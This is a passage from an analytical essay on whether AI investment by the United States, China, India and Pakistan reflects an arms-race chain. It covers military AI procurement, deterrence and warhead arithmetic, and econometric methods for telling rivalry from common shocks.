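Mutual deterrence may be an important exception. If each state can retaliate after an attack, neither has much reason to attack first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this with a threshold. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of carrying out the strike. Striking is worthwhile only if the value of victory is greater than

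(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

With invented values of 10 for I and 1,000 for D, victory has to be worth more than 1,020 to justify a strike with an even chance of success, and more than 9,100 if the chance is one in ten. A state whose missiles can survive an attack is therefore safer. Its enemy may be safer too, because a government that trusts its missiles to survive does not need to launch them in a panic.

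This benefit shrinks when either side has missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's silos, because such missiles raise π. Deterrence also does not prevent all fighting. India, for example, struck Pakistani bases in May 2025.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that the size of the possible catastrophe does not affect a state's decision to go ahead in a race to human-level AI. A nuclear power that waits can usually expect to survive, but a state that delays its AI project does not stop its rival from causing a catastrophe. This finding assumes that waiting does nothing to reduce the danger. In the model by Stafford and his co-authors, states that wait can learn to use the technology more safely, so a worse disaster gives them a reason to be cautious.

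## Which AI spending is aimed at a particular enemy?

Swarms of armed drones and software that recognises submarines by their sound have no commercial customers. Armed forces buy them to use against an enemy, so this is where AI spending should look most like spending on warheads. Even here, it is often unclear which enemy the buyers have in mind. The best public evidence, which leaves out secret programmes, comes from American budget requests, in which officials tell Congress what they want to buy, and from notices in which Chinese military units tell companies what they want made.

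### Drones and swarms

The American programme most closely connected with China is Replicator, which the Biden administration set up to buy thousands of cheap, expendable drones. Breaking Defense reports that the drones were particularly for use in the Pacific. According to MiGFlug's *$54.6 Billion in One Year*, a company blog post and so a weak source, the aim was to counter China's advantage in numbers there. If so, the US would have had less need for the drones if China's forces had been smaller.

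The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has since absorbed Replicator, and officials gave a different reason for its much larger budget. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the 2027 request, pointed to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The Department of War's overview of the request likewise cites lessons from "recent conflicts" and names no opponent. Bego considers Russia's invasion of Ukraine a major reason for the renewed interest in military technology worldwide. An army that learns from another country's war may want drones regardless of who its own enemies are. Whitney's reason would therefore still hold if China's forces shrank, although the original case for Replicator would weaken.

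The department divides its $53.6 billion drone request into five parts. It wants $16.9 billion for the drones themselves and $14.4 billion for defences against other countries' drones, enough to protect more than 250 sites. Another $13.5 billion would pay for a supply network of leased sites and thousands of containers that commercial carriers could move. The rest is for software that lets drones work together ($4.5 billion) and for training and staff ($4.3 billion).

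The supply network is the best clue to a particular opponent, because in a war over Taiwan, American forces would have to move drones a very long way while under attack. But the network would also be useful in the Persian Gulf. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), officials have said that a funding request for operations against Iran might include weapons that are also in the 2027 budget.

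Much of the roughly 240-fold rise in the group's budget reflects a change in bookkeeping rather than a sudden reaction to something. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new figure combines all the department's work on unmanned systems. For 2026, the department had requested $16.5 billion for drones and defences against them. The $53.6 billion is a little over three times that amount and covers several years.

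Senators have been more willing to name opponents. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the draft budget reflects the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The budget is therefore a response to named enemies, but there are four of them, and the committee cited them as reasons for the whole budget rather than for AI spending in particular.

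There is less evidence about Chinese drones. The Decoder reports that China displayed autonomous combat aircraft at a military parade in September 2025, but a parade is weak evidence of what the army is buying. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. It leaves most of the drone requests for later work, but describes one for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. That is far enough to cross the Taiwan Strait, though the system would work just as well elsewhere. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* mentions requests from other units for DJI drones and Unitree robot dogs, which civilians can also buy.

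### Cyber operations

The Department of War has published very little about AI for cyber operations. It requested $500 million for projects that include automating work that supports cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance, so that it can "stay ahead of our adversaries". It also requested $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", which it describes only as speeding up "disruptive capabilities". The name implies an opponent, but the details are secret.

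More is known about China's targets. The Pentagon believes that in a war, China would use cyberattacks to disrupt an enemy's command systems, supplies and essential services. Probasco and her colleagues cite two hacking campaigns, Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, as signs that China is already monitoring American telecommunications and may be able to disrupt American infrastructure. They do not say the hackers relied on AI.

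The most specific clue in the procurement requests concerns Japan. One unit wanted AI to test various encryption methods, probably including MISTY1, which the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues suspect that the army wants to read old intercepted messages as well as new ones. The same tests could also help China choose safer encryption.

Other requests had no particular foreign target. One was for a platform that would lure intruders into fake systems and trace them to their source, which would work against hackers from any country. Several were for software to monitor phone users for gambling, online borrowing and attempts to reach foreign websites. It is unclear whether those users are soldiers or civilians. The army may worry that foreign spies could blackmail a soldier with debts, but it would probably want to know about the debts even without that risk.

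Like the general-purpose models discussed earlier, a tool that exploits a flaw in widely used software can threaten many countries. Hidden access to one country's power grid is much more like a missile assigned to a target, because it is useless against any other country's grid.

### Intelligence and targeting

Probasco and her colleagues found the most evidence of a particular opponent in requests for systems to find ships, submarines and satellites. Chinese units wanted AI that could recognise underwater objects by sound, build three-dimensional images of small ones and help torpedoes home in on their targets. They also wanted maps of the ocean's noise, saltiness and temperature, which all affect how well sonar works. Chinese planners have reason to worry about American submarines, which are harder to detect than their own and could be important in a war over Taiwan.

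The United States is the likely target, though the researchers partly inferred this. Ocean maps are also useful for fishing and weather forecasting, and the researchers assumed a military purpose because the army had asked for them. The requests about space are even harder to interpret because several use a Chinese word for "target" that can also mean any object a sensor is supposed to detect. Training may make the submarine software more specific to one enemy, because a program that has learned the sound of American submarines would presumably be less useful against Indian ones.

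China also wants military AI for reasons that have little to do with American capabilities. Its army hopes software will make up for perceived weaknesses among its officers, who would need that help even if the American navy shrank. Other units wanted translation from Ukrainian, face recognition at base gates, and portable equipment for making fake videos in Tibet.

Most of the projects have small budgets and last three to six months, which suggests the army is experimenting. The researchers did not count the requests by purpose and had no access to secret ones, so nobody can calculate from their work what share of Chinese military AI is meant for use against the United States.

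It is also hard to tell from a military's suppliers whether its AI spending is aimed at a particular enemy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that nearly three-quarters of 338 suppliers of AI-related goods to the Chinese military reported no state ownership. Many of these companies advertise technology for both civilian and military customers.

American spending on targeting is less specific. Besides the $2.3 billion for two command systems, the Department of War wants $7.7 billion for radar satellites that track aircraft, first over certain regions and eventually over the whole world. The department does not describe the satellites as an AI project, but software cannot find targets without sensor data, and these sensors cost far more than the $500 million for AI projects.

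The table judges each kind of spending by the four senses in which an investment can be directed at a rival.

| Spending | Cause | Size | Design | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American drones | China at first, later also the war in Ukraine | Little sign of a rival | Suitable for many wars | Could make Chinese forces less secure |
| American cyber and targeting AI | Unnamed adversaries | Unknown | Mostly secret | Probably makes several countries less secure |
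| Chinese cyber AI | Partly the United States, perhaps Japan | Unknown | Specific only when built for one country's systems | Adds to an existing threat to the United States |
| Chinese targeting AI | American submarines and satellites, and weak Chinese officers | Unknown, but small trials so far | Most specific for submarines | Depends on whether the trials succeed |

These programmes differ from warheads most in how their size is decided. The Department of War's overview says the department will prioritise drones that American industry can supply and replace. It contains no calculation of how many drones a war with China would require, which a planner could work out from the number of Chinese ships and the share of drones likely to reach them.

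In October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, requested about $50 billion for autonomous systems and called it a one-time investment. He expected hundreds of thousands of attack drones this year and millions in later years. Oliverio (2026) notes in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that this may or may not be the same money as the earlier request. A force sized to counter a growing rival would normally need more money as the rival grew, so a single large purchase looks more like an attempt to get factories started.

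### How better tracking could add warheads

Military AI could also change the number of nuclear weapons a state thinks it needs. In the earlier example, a state needed 157 warheads to hit 50 targets. Suppose that an enemy uses AI to track mobile missiles or submarines more reliably, and the share expected to survive an attack falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If nothing else changes, the requirement becomes

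50 / (0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 313

If AI also improved the enemy's missile defences, so that 40 per cent of working warheads got through instead of 80 per cent, the state would need 625 warheads.

In this example, the enemy has added no warheads and the threatened state has spent nothing on AI. The threatened state's reaction therefore wouldn't show up in a comparison of the two countries' AI budgets, and a comparison of their warheads would show it arming for no apparent reason.

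James Fearon doubts that AI will let any country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he points out that the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target. Fearon draws on a 2023 book by Edward Geist, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine data from many sensors into one reliable picture.

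This is an argument about how hard the task is, not a test of any tracking system. It is a good reason to doubt that an attack could destroy every weapon, but it doesn't show whether AI could help destroy half or three-quarters of them. The Chinese procurement requests show that the army wants to get better at finding submarines, but not whether any of the systems worked or entered service.

An attacker who is unsure whether tracking works has a reason to hold back, because a few surviving warheads could destroy its cities. The same uncertainty gives a defender a reason to build more, in case tracking does work. Suppose planners see a one-in-five chance that the surviving share has dropped to 0.25. The average share is still 0.45, but planners who want enough warheads even in the bad case need 313 warheads. Fearon may therefore be right that a disarming attack will remain too risky to try,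 but fear of AI may still lead to larger arsenals. He accepts that states may build more or different weapons if AI weakens their ability to retaliate, and he thinks this could be dangerous and expensive.

### Decoys, movement and concealment

A state can often protect its missiles without building more of them. Suppose the state with 157 warheads puts each on its own truck. An enemy with good tracking and 118 missiles to spare can destroy 118 trucks, so only a quarter survive. If the state adds 79 decoys that the enemy cannot tell from real trucks, the enemy has to spread its 118 missiles over 236 vehicles, and about half the real trucks survive. In this example, 79 decoys substitute for 156 warheads.

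AI could also help the enemy recognise decoys. If the enemy picked out half of them, about 40 per cent of the real trucks would survive and the requirement would be nearly 200 warheads. The threatened state could use its own AI to make the decoys more convincing. An enemy with enough missiles might fire at everything, so decoys can give it a reason to build more.

Moving the missiles helps too. Fearon notes that even a superintelligence could not predict a coin toss, because it would lack the necessary information. A truck crew that chose its next hiding place by tossing a coin would be equally unpredictable, although a satellite might still see the truck arrive.

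If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could hide their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. States could also guard against cyberattacks on the systems that control their weapons by disconnecting those systems more thoroughly from outside networks.

Russia has already responded to a different threat by changing the type of weapon it builds. Worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile interceptors cannot stop.

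The effect can reach a third country, depending on which counter-measure the threatened state chooses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that American tracking leads China to increase its force from 157 warheads to 313, and that the new missiles can also destroy Indian ones. If the share of India's warheads likely to survive then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, India needs about 39 more to threaten the same 50 targets, and Pakistan may respond in turn. The American investment in AI would then have affected the nuclear forces of China, India and possibly Pakistan without any of them spending more on AI.

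If China bought decoys instead, India would have little new to fear, because a decoy cannot destroy anything. The effect would also not spread beyond India if India saw no need to respond.

### A small share of the money

In the United States, the requests for drones, the two command systems, the classified deterrence programme and the projects that include cyber operations total $58.8 billion. That is about 7 per cent of the combined total of these requests and the roughly $730 billion that the four largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026. This overstates the spending on AI, because much of the drone money would pay for aircraft, interceptors and containers. If only the software that lets drones work together counts as AI, the sum falls to $9.7 billion, or 1.3 per cent.

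Both percentages include money meant for use against countries other than China, and most of it is in the $350 billion package that Congress seems unlikely to pass. Secret programmes could raise the share. Probasco and her colleagues did not add up the budgets in the requests, so there is no comparable total for China.

A rival's reaction depends on the harm it expects from the AI, which may have little to do with the AI's cost. The threatened state in the tracking example would need 156 more warheads whether its enemy had spent $100 million or $10 billion on the software.

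## What observable signs would show AI competition passing from rival to rival?

If engineers found a way to halve the cost of training an AI model, the United States, China, India and Pakistan would each have a new reason to buy chips, whatever the others did. An event that makes several states invest at once is a common shock, and its effects can look just like competition passing from rival to rival. Common shocks are probably frequent in AI because developers in different countries read much of the same research.

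Simultaneous investments do not prove a race, though writers sometimes treat them as proof. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) presents four investments that appeared within a year as examples of a global arms race: a $52 billion plan by Alibaba, an $11 billion technology fund from the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, an $8 billion national AI fund and €20 billion for European AI "giga factories". Nothing in the list shows that one investment was a response to another. The paper also draws a comparison to the Cold War because countries are adding computing capacity without a clear short-term purpose, but this fits a bet on a promising technology as well as it fits a race.

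### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski calls this difficulty the "reflection problem". In a lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. However long they watched, someone who knew nothing about mirrors could not tell whether the person moved the image, the image moved the person, or something else moved both.

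A little algebra shows how serious the problem is. Let two similar states each raise their spending by s because of a common shock, and by a further b for every unit the other adds. If each ends up spending x more, then x = s + bx, which gives

x = s / (1 − b)

If both states spend 10 more, the shock may explain the whole increase (s = 10 and b = 0), or the states may also be reacting to each other, either moderately (s = 5 and b = 0.5) or very strongly (s = 1 and b = 0.9). The spending figures fit all three cases, so rivalry could explain none of the increase or nearly all of it.

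Manski (1991) showed in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* that researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone whom people compare themselves with. An analyst studying states therefore has to identify the rivals, for instance from border disputes or military doctrine, before looking at their spending. Manski also listed the three kinds of evidence that can bear on such questions: controlled experiments, what people say about their reasons, and what they do.

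*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development in an imaginary race. It tested whether they responded mainly to the danger, their own taste for risk or their position against the other player. According to the title, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. The experiment shows that people can react to a rival's lead, but participants chose how safely to develop AI, not how much to invest, and individual players may not behave like finance ministries. Researchers cannot randomly assign rivals to real states, so an analyst has to rely on what officials say and what governments do.

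Manski advises researchers to start with what the data can establish under weak assumptions, even if that is only a range of values. For example, the warhead totals already put India's reaction slope to China below a half, unless something else was shrinking India's arsenal at the same time.

### Richardson's equation

The standard model of arms spending comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. If x is a country's level of arms and y is its rival's, then

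dx/dt = ky − ax + g

The left-hand side is how fast the country's arms are growing. The term ky is its reaction to the rival. The term ax is what Richardson called fatigue, the country's weariness as arms become more expensive to maintain, and g is a standing grievance that would lead the country to arm even if the rival had no weapons. The rival's equation has the same form but its own coefficients.

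The country stops adding arms when the right-hand side reaches zero, at x = (k/a)y + g/a, so its long-run reaction slope is k/a. With invented values of 0.2 for k and 0.4 for a, the slope is 0.5, which means that if a rival adds 10, the country eventually adds 5. If it adjusts once a year, it adds 2 in the first year and 1.2 in the second, and is still slightly short of 5 after five years. An analyst who measured the response after one year would therefore estimate a slope of 0.2 rather than 0.5. This error is a real danger for AI, where most of the large investments are only a few years old.

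Richardson tested the model on the two alliances that fought the First World War. Their military spending grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, which the equations allow when both sides react strongly and fatigue has little effect, and Richardson took this as support. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains that this support is weak because each country's own arms industry could have produced the same growth without any reaction to the enemy. The growth could also have come from two countries both responding to a third. The coefficient a is ambiguous too, because the equation is the same whether a measures fatigue, the speed at which a government moves towards its target, or bureaucratic inertia.

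Smith adds that three countries may be unstable together even if every pair is stable. Suppose each country raises its spending by 0.6 units for every unit that another adds. Between two countries, a rise of 10 leads to a rise of 6, then 3.6, and the responses die away. With three, each country responds to both of the others, so it adds 1.2 units when they each add one, and spending keeps growing. Studying one pair at a time is necessary to establish a chain, but it can understate how far the competition will go.

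Richardson said the equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". But a government that expects its rival to build may build first, so its reaction would come before the rival's buildup.

### What happened when economists tried this on India and Pakistan

*Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?* (Sheikh and Aslam, 2015) reviews studies that disagree even about whether one country's defence spending rises or falls when the other's increases. This ought to be an easy case, because the two countries' hostility is old and open and decades of defence budgets are available.

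Hollist, using data from 1949 to 1973, found that India and Pakistan each spent less when the other spent more, and suspected that domestic causes mattered more. Deger and Sen, using data from 1960 to 1985, found that Pakistan responded to India but not the reverse. A 1999 study by Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith found that between 1962 and 1996 each country spent more when the other did. Oren's 1994 study found that each country spent more when the other behaved more aggressively, but less when the other merely spent more. If governments respond to hostility in this way, an analyst who compares only budgets will miss the reaction.

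Sheikh and Aslam studied 1972 to 2010 and got opposite results from two methods applied to the same data. An ordinary regression suggests that Pakistan cut its defence budget by 17 cents for each dollar India added, and that India cut its budget by 94 cents for each dollar Pakistan added. But ordinary regression is unreliable when each budget affects the other, so they prefer the generalised method of moments (GMM), which uses past spending to try to isolate each country's influence on the other. The GMM estimates are that Pakistan added 45 cents for each dollar India added, and that India added $2.21 for each dollar Pakistan added. They conclude that an arms race exists.

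The GMM figures do not support this conclusion, because the two estimated equations are the same equation. Pakistan's coefficient is 0.4524, and 1 divided by 0.4524 is 2.21, which is India's coefficient. Every other term also matches the Indian equation once the Pakistani equation is rearranged to put the change in Indian spending on the left. Sheikh and Aslam have therefore measured a single relationship between the two budgets, an example of Manski's mirror. This also explains why the grievance term suggests hostility in Pakistan's equation and friendship in India's, which they note as an oddity. When they instead related each country's spending to both countries' spending in the previous year, neither country's response to the other was distinguishable from zero.

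Smith reports that the relationship between the two budgets was fairly stable from 1962 to 1997 and then seems to have broken down around when both countries tested nuclear weapons. A reaction slope estimated before a major change in technology may therefore be useless after it.

Larger samples have not settled the question. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, studied 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. Among the 35 for which they could estimate a separate response to rivals, eight clearly spent more when their rivals did, and five, including Pakistan, clearly spent less. The results for India and China were too uncertain to classify. More countries showed a clear response than chance would produce, but the responses went in both directions, and each country had at most 16 years of data.

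Dunne and colleagues found that countries responded more consistently to the military spending of all the neighbours and regional powers that affect their security, friendly or not. When that spending was 10 per cent higher, a country devoted about 1.2 per cent more of its income to defence. Rivals' spending had no clear additional effect. They suggest that neighbours may be copying each other's latest equipment or facing the same threats. They measured one common shock directly, finding that a group of twelve Middle Eastern countries spent roughly 15 per cent more in the years of the two Iraq crises than their other circumstances would predict.

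China and India form the middle of the Asian chain, but *China, India and the contest for the Indo-Pacific* (Robertson, Yuan and Mudiyanselage, 2019) found no statistical evidence that their military spending affects each other. It did find that China was rapidly increasing its equipment per soldier, which total spending cannot show. So economists have not reliably found the links of the chain even with decades of data on ordinary defence budgets. AI budgets are newer and harder to define, so an analyst would almost certainly fail to find the links from those budgets alone.

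### A chain and a common shock compared

Suppose China adds 0.5 units of AI spending for each unit the United States adds, India adds 0.3 for each Chinese unit, and Pakistan adds 0.4 for each Indian unit. These numbers are invented. If the United States spends 10 more units, China spends 5 more, India 1.5 and Pakistan 0.6.

Now suppose that a technical breakthrough raises spending in all four countries at once, and that each country's increase depends on the size of its economy and its technology industry. The increases might again be 10, 5, 1.5 and 0.6. But in this case the other three countries would have raised their spending by the same amounts even if the United States had not, whereas in the chain they would not have raised it at all.

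In practice, the data will mix responses to rivals with responses to the breakthrough. If half of each apparent response were due to the breakthrough, the true slopes would be 0.25, 0.15 and 0.2. An American rise of 10 would then add only 0.075 in Pakistan through the chain, an eighth of the original 0.6, because halving each of the three slopes halves the final effect three times. Even 0.6 would be too small to notice if Pakistan's spending normally varied by 1 from year to year. It therefore makes sense to look for reactions between adjacent links in the chain, where the effects are larger.

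### Timing after a surprise

When a state unexpectedly releases an AI model or announces a programme, an analyst can look for a reaction by comparing its rival's spending plans before and after, because the rival cannot have planned for the surprise. A prompt revision suggests a reaction if countries that have no quarrel with the first state do not change their plans. It counts against a reaction if the rival had already committed the money, or if these bystanders raised their plans just as much. For example, if the rival raised its planned spending by 8 units and similar bystanders raised theirs by 5, rivalry would probably account for about 3.

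Reactions to a rival's surprise advance are hard to interpret because the advance usually brings technical news as well. DeepSeek's cheaply developed R1, for example, gave governments and companies everywhere a reason to change their plans whether or not they feared China. A ministry that has to wait for the next budget can also appear to be following a foreign company that ordered chips within weeks of a breakthrough, when both were responding to the breakthrough.

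Secrecy makes the dates less certain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies whose newest capabilities become visible to competitors only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead before anyone can respond, which makes an agreement to slow down harder to sustain. Among states, the same delay would put time between a rival's advance and the reaction to it. A government that learned of a model from its spies might even respond before the public release, and an analyst would then wrongly conclude that it had acted independently.

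### Amounts taken from a rival's numbers

Before the First World War, Britain aimed for a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. Anyone who knew the size of those navies could work out the British target. A planning document that based an AI programme's size on a rival's chips, data centres or drones would be a sign that the programme was directed at that rival in the same way.

*AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of how states build AI capacity, helps to distinguish a target set in response to a rival from an ordinary one. In the model, a state may invest because it needs more than it has, or because it is watching an adversary's relative power. A state that needs 100 units of compute and has 60 will want 40 more whatever its rival does. But a state that insists on having 20% more compute than its rival will raise its target from 96 units to 120 when the rival grows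 from 80 to 100.

Officials can easily fake this sign by quoting a rival's figure to support a budget they already wanted. The best check is what they do when the figure falls. If intelligence agencies discover that the rival has fewer chips than they thought, a target that depends on the rival should come down. If officials find a different justification and keep the money, the rival's figure was probably an excuse. The evidence is ambiguous when a government raises its target as the rival gains but never lowers it, because bureaucracies are reluctant to give up money whatever the reason.

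A country can also react to a rival by cutting its budget. Smith describes an argument by Brito and Intriligator that some new military technologies reward scale, so the leader's advantage grows and weaker opponents turn to other methods, such as terrorism. If AI works this way, a country that falls far behind might respond to its rival by moving money from AI to something else, which would make its reaction slope negative.

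### Systems that copy or counter a rival's

Castle builders and siege engineers once designed against each other's work. Smith uses this case to show that two sides can compete without buying the same thing. A comparison of spending on castles would have left out the spending on siege engines.

A countermeasure is strong evidence that an investment is directed at a rival, because it has little use without the system it counters. One example would be software that jams a particular country's drone control signals. The evidence would be stronger still if the buyer changed the software each time that country changed its signals. A defence that works against any drone is weaker evidence.

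Buying a weapon similar to a rival's is weaker evidence of a reaction to that rival, because both countries may be responding to the same event. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes smaller wars as testing grounds for military AI and arms-race dynamics as already observable. But a successful test in someone else's war, such as that of drones in Ukraine, can lead unconnected armies to buy similar weapons. An analyst could check whether the weapon has features that only make sense against the rival, such as a range or sensor suited to its coast, and whether countries without that rival bought the same model.

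### Offers of restraint that name another state

A government that offers to slow its AI investment if a particular rival does the same shows which state that investment depends on. Einhorn and Sidhu looked for this kind of dependence in nuclear policy by asking whether an agreement between two countries would need a third to accept the same limits, or at least to offer some supporting measure. The equivalent for AI would be an Indian offer to limit military AI if China did, or a Chinese offer to do so if the United States did.

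If a government offers to limit its AI development in return for the same from a rival, that suggests it is responding to the rival. The offer is convincing if it includes inspections or would be expensive to carry out, and if the government keeps its word when the rival accepts. It is less convincing when the government knows the rival will refuse. If a government limits itself without asking for anything in return, or continues at full speed after its rival has stopped, that suggests it is not responding to the rival.

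A minister who says that the country cannot regulate AI until China does may mainly want to avoid regulation for domestic political reasons. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments profess support for responsible AI while using the idea of a race to postpone binding rules, both at home and in international talks. One test is whether the minister's government adopts rules when China does. Even then, a state could accept safety rules without spending less on AI.

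### Spending that continues when profits disappear

AI investment that continues after expected profits fall may be directed at a foreign rival, if a government is sustaining it because of that rival. Analysts can look for this sign only when orders or expected revenue fall, because the drop in AI share prices in autumn 2026 did not by itself show that customers had left.

Spending can stay high for a while for ordinary reasons. A company may have signed contracts it cannot cancel, and a half-finished data centre may be worth completing even if nobody would start it now, so new projects are better evidence of rivalry than total spending. A government rescue of AI companies on the same terms as carmakers and banks would be weak evidence of AI rivalry, but help reserved for the companies whose models its armed forces use would be stronger evidence.

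### Compute and models closed to others

A state that regards AI as a weapon against a rival has reason to keep it from that rival. It might reserve data centres for its own agencies, classify research or stop developers from publishing open-weight models. Who keeps access matters more than how much the state restricts, so sharing a model with allies while withholding it from one neighbour is much better evidence of rivalry than withholding it from everybody.

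Developers also keep models closed for commercial reasons, since a company that gives its best model away may find it hard to sell. Others fear that criminals will misuse open models. A government may also want sovereign AI, meaning models and compute under its own control, because it depends on a foreign supplier, quite possibly a friendly one, that might cut it off. A country that built its own data centres for fear of losing access to American services would be responding to the United States without regarding it as a military rival.

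A state may also try to degrade its rival's resources instead of adding to its own, as *AI Sovereignty* describes. Export controls that cut off the rival's supplies would be one example.

### Abnormal growth in military AI budgets

Wallace's threshold for an arms race, growth of more than 10 per cent a year after inflation, can serve as a warning sign. Two rivals whose military AI budgets both stayed above it for several years would deserve close attention, particularly if their other military spending grew normally. Slow growth is only weak evidence that rivals are not reacting to each other.

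Growth rates are easy to inflate. A new programme that goes from $1 million to $2 million has grown by 100 per cent, and a ministry can create growth by relabelling old software projects as AI. Rising costs can also make growth look larger than it is. Robertson and colleagues found that Chinese and Indian defence spending grew much more slowly once they allowed for rising wages and other military costs. If a budget grows by 10 per cent while those costs rise by 6 per cent, it buys less than 4 per cent more.

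A common shock could also produce several of these signs at once. A breakthrough could lead two states to revise their plans in the same month, buy similar systems and double their military AI budgets. An analyst who treated these as three separate pieces of evidence would overstate the case for rivalry, because all three would have the same cause. A planning target that falls when the rival's total falls is stronger evidence than all three together, because a breakthrough would not produce it.

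### The middle-state test

All these signs concern two states at a time. Evidence of a chain must also show a change travelling through one country to reach the next. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2019) explain in *Peer Effects in Networks* how missing links in a network can help detect this. If Ann influences Bob and Bob influences Carol, but Ann and Carol have no contact, then something that directly affects only Ann can affect Carol only through Bob. The method works when "peers of peers are not peers", and only after the researcher has dealt with common shocks.

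If competition passes along the chain, a change in spending at one end should reach the state at the other end only through the state in the middle. If the middle state doesn't change its spending, the far state shouldn't change its spending either. The table repeats the hypothetical American rise of 10 and shows what would happen if India kept its spending unchanged for its own reasons.

| | Chain | Common shock | Chain, India unchanged | Common shock, India unchanged |
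|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| China | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| India | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pakistan | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The first two columns are identical, and only the last two show the difference. If Pakistan's increase disappears when India makes no increase, it came through India. If it falls only from 0.6 to 0.4, about a third of it came through India and the rest had another source. The same test applies to China, which is also a middle state, between the United States and India.

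The starting change must directly affect only the first country. A domestic political event is more suitable than a better chip, which everyone can use. The likely failure of the Pentagon's request for AI infrastructure could be an example, since it would result from an American election rather than an advance in AI. If China then cut its own military AI plans and countries outside the rivalry did not, that would be evidence of a link between the rivals, just as matching increases would be. However, China may never have expected Congress to approve the money, in which case the failure would give it little reason to respond.

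Countries in this chain also have ties to countries that are not their neighbours in it. Einhorn and Sidhu note that India and the United States worry about Chinese cooperation with Pakistan, while Pakistan worries about American cooperation with India. If the United States gave AI systems to India, Pakistan might respond even though China had done nothing. And if China supplied Pakistan with 0.1 units for each unit it added itself, a Chinese increase of 5 units would give Pakistan 0.5 even if India added nothing. AI would then be spreading through cooperation, but an analyst who looked only at the totals could mistake this for rivalry.

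The reason the middle state did not respond also matters. If a regional recession stopped India from spending, it may have stopped Pakistan too, so Pakistan's spending could fail to rise even without a chain. If India ignored a Chinese programme because it was harmless to everyone in the region, Pakistan would have had no reason to respond either. The best case would be one where a purely Indian cause, such as a budget dispute in parliament, held back an investment that India had already planned as a response to China.

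## Do the United States and China invest in AI because of each other?

The United States and China plainly respond to each other over chips. There is much less evidence that either country's total AI spending depends on the other's, although American officials in particular often talk as if it did.

### What officials write about each other

Two groups of political scientists have studied national AI documents to see how governments describe the competition. The first group read 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union to find out what each government expects to gain, who it expects to do the work, why it wants AI and what it thinks AI is. Governments that saw an arms race would describe one side's gain as the other's loss, treat each country as a single competitor, put security first and regard AI as a weapon. *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, by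 Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, summarises the results in German.

The papers fit this description only in part. Governments switch between treating AI as a zero-sum contest and as a source of shared gains, and the Americans put the most weight on relative advantage. All three write about networks of companies, ministries and universities, and discuss security together with growth and status. They occasionally mention weapons, as in a Chinese reference to "killer bees", but more often describe AI as a key technology for the whole economy. Schmid and colleagues therefore prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race", in which states, companies and researchers compete for technological supremacy while continuing to cooperate. PEASEC, the Darmstadt research group where two of them work, says in its summary *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* that governments rarely use their opportunities to cooperate.

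*Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) analyses 81 official documents that the same three powers published between 2016 and mid-2023. It treats each power's documents as a story with a setting, a cast and a plot. In the American story, the United States is a leader under challenge, China is its main strategic competitor, and the plot is to win the race or at least not lose it. The Chinese documents that outsiders can read give more space to the economy and society than to the armed forces. In them, China acknowledges only implicitly that the United States is ahead, and the plot ends with China as a global AI superpower by 2030.

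Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues think confrontation is most likely over hardware, data and computing. They see less danger in competition for talent and research, where the powers depend on one another. They also suspect that governments want to lead in AI partly for status, much as Chile and Argentina wanted warships.

American officials name their rival more readily than Chinese officials do, but this does not show that American investment is aimed more at a rival. The Chinese government may keep its military thinking out of public documents, and American officials have good reason to mention China when they want money from Congress. Daniel Lambach worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. The second study stops in mid-2023, and the papers that Schmid and her colleagues quote date from 2017 to 2021, so neither study covers the years of heaviest spending.

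A stricter test is whether governments fund the specific sums that officials propose when they cite a rival. The 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmid and her colleagues quote, warned that China could overtake the United States. It proposed doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Under that plan, spending would have been $16 billion in 2025, but the White House requested only about $3 billion for that year.

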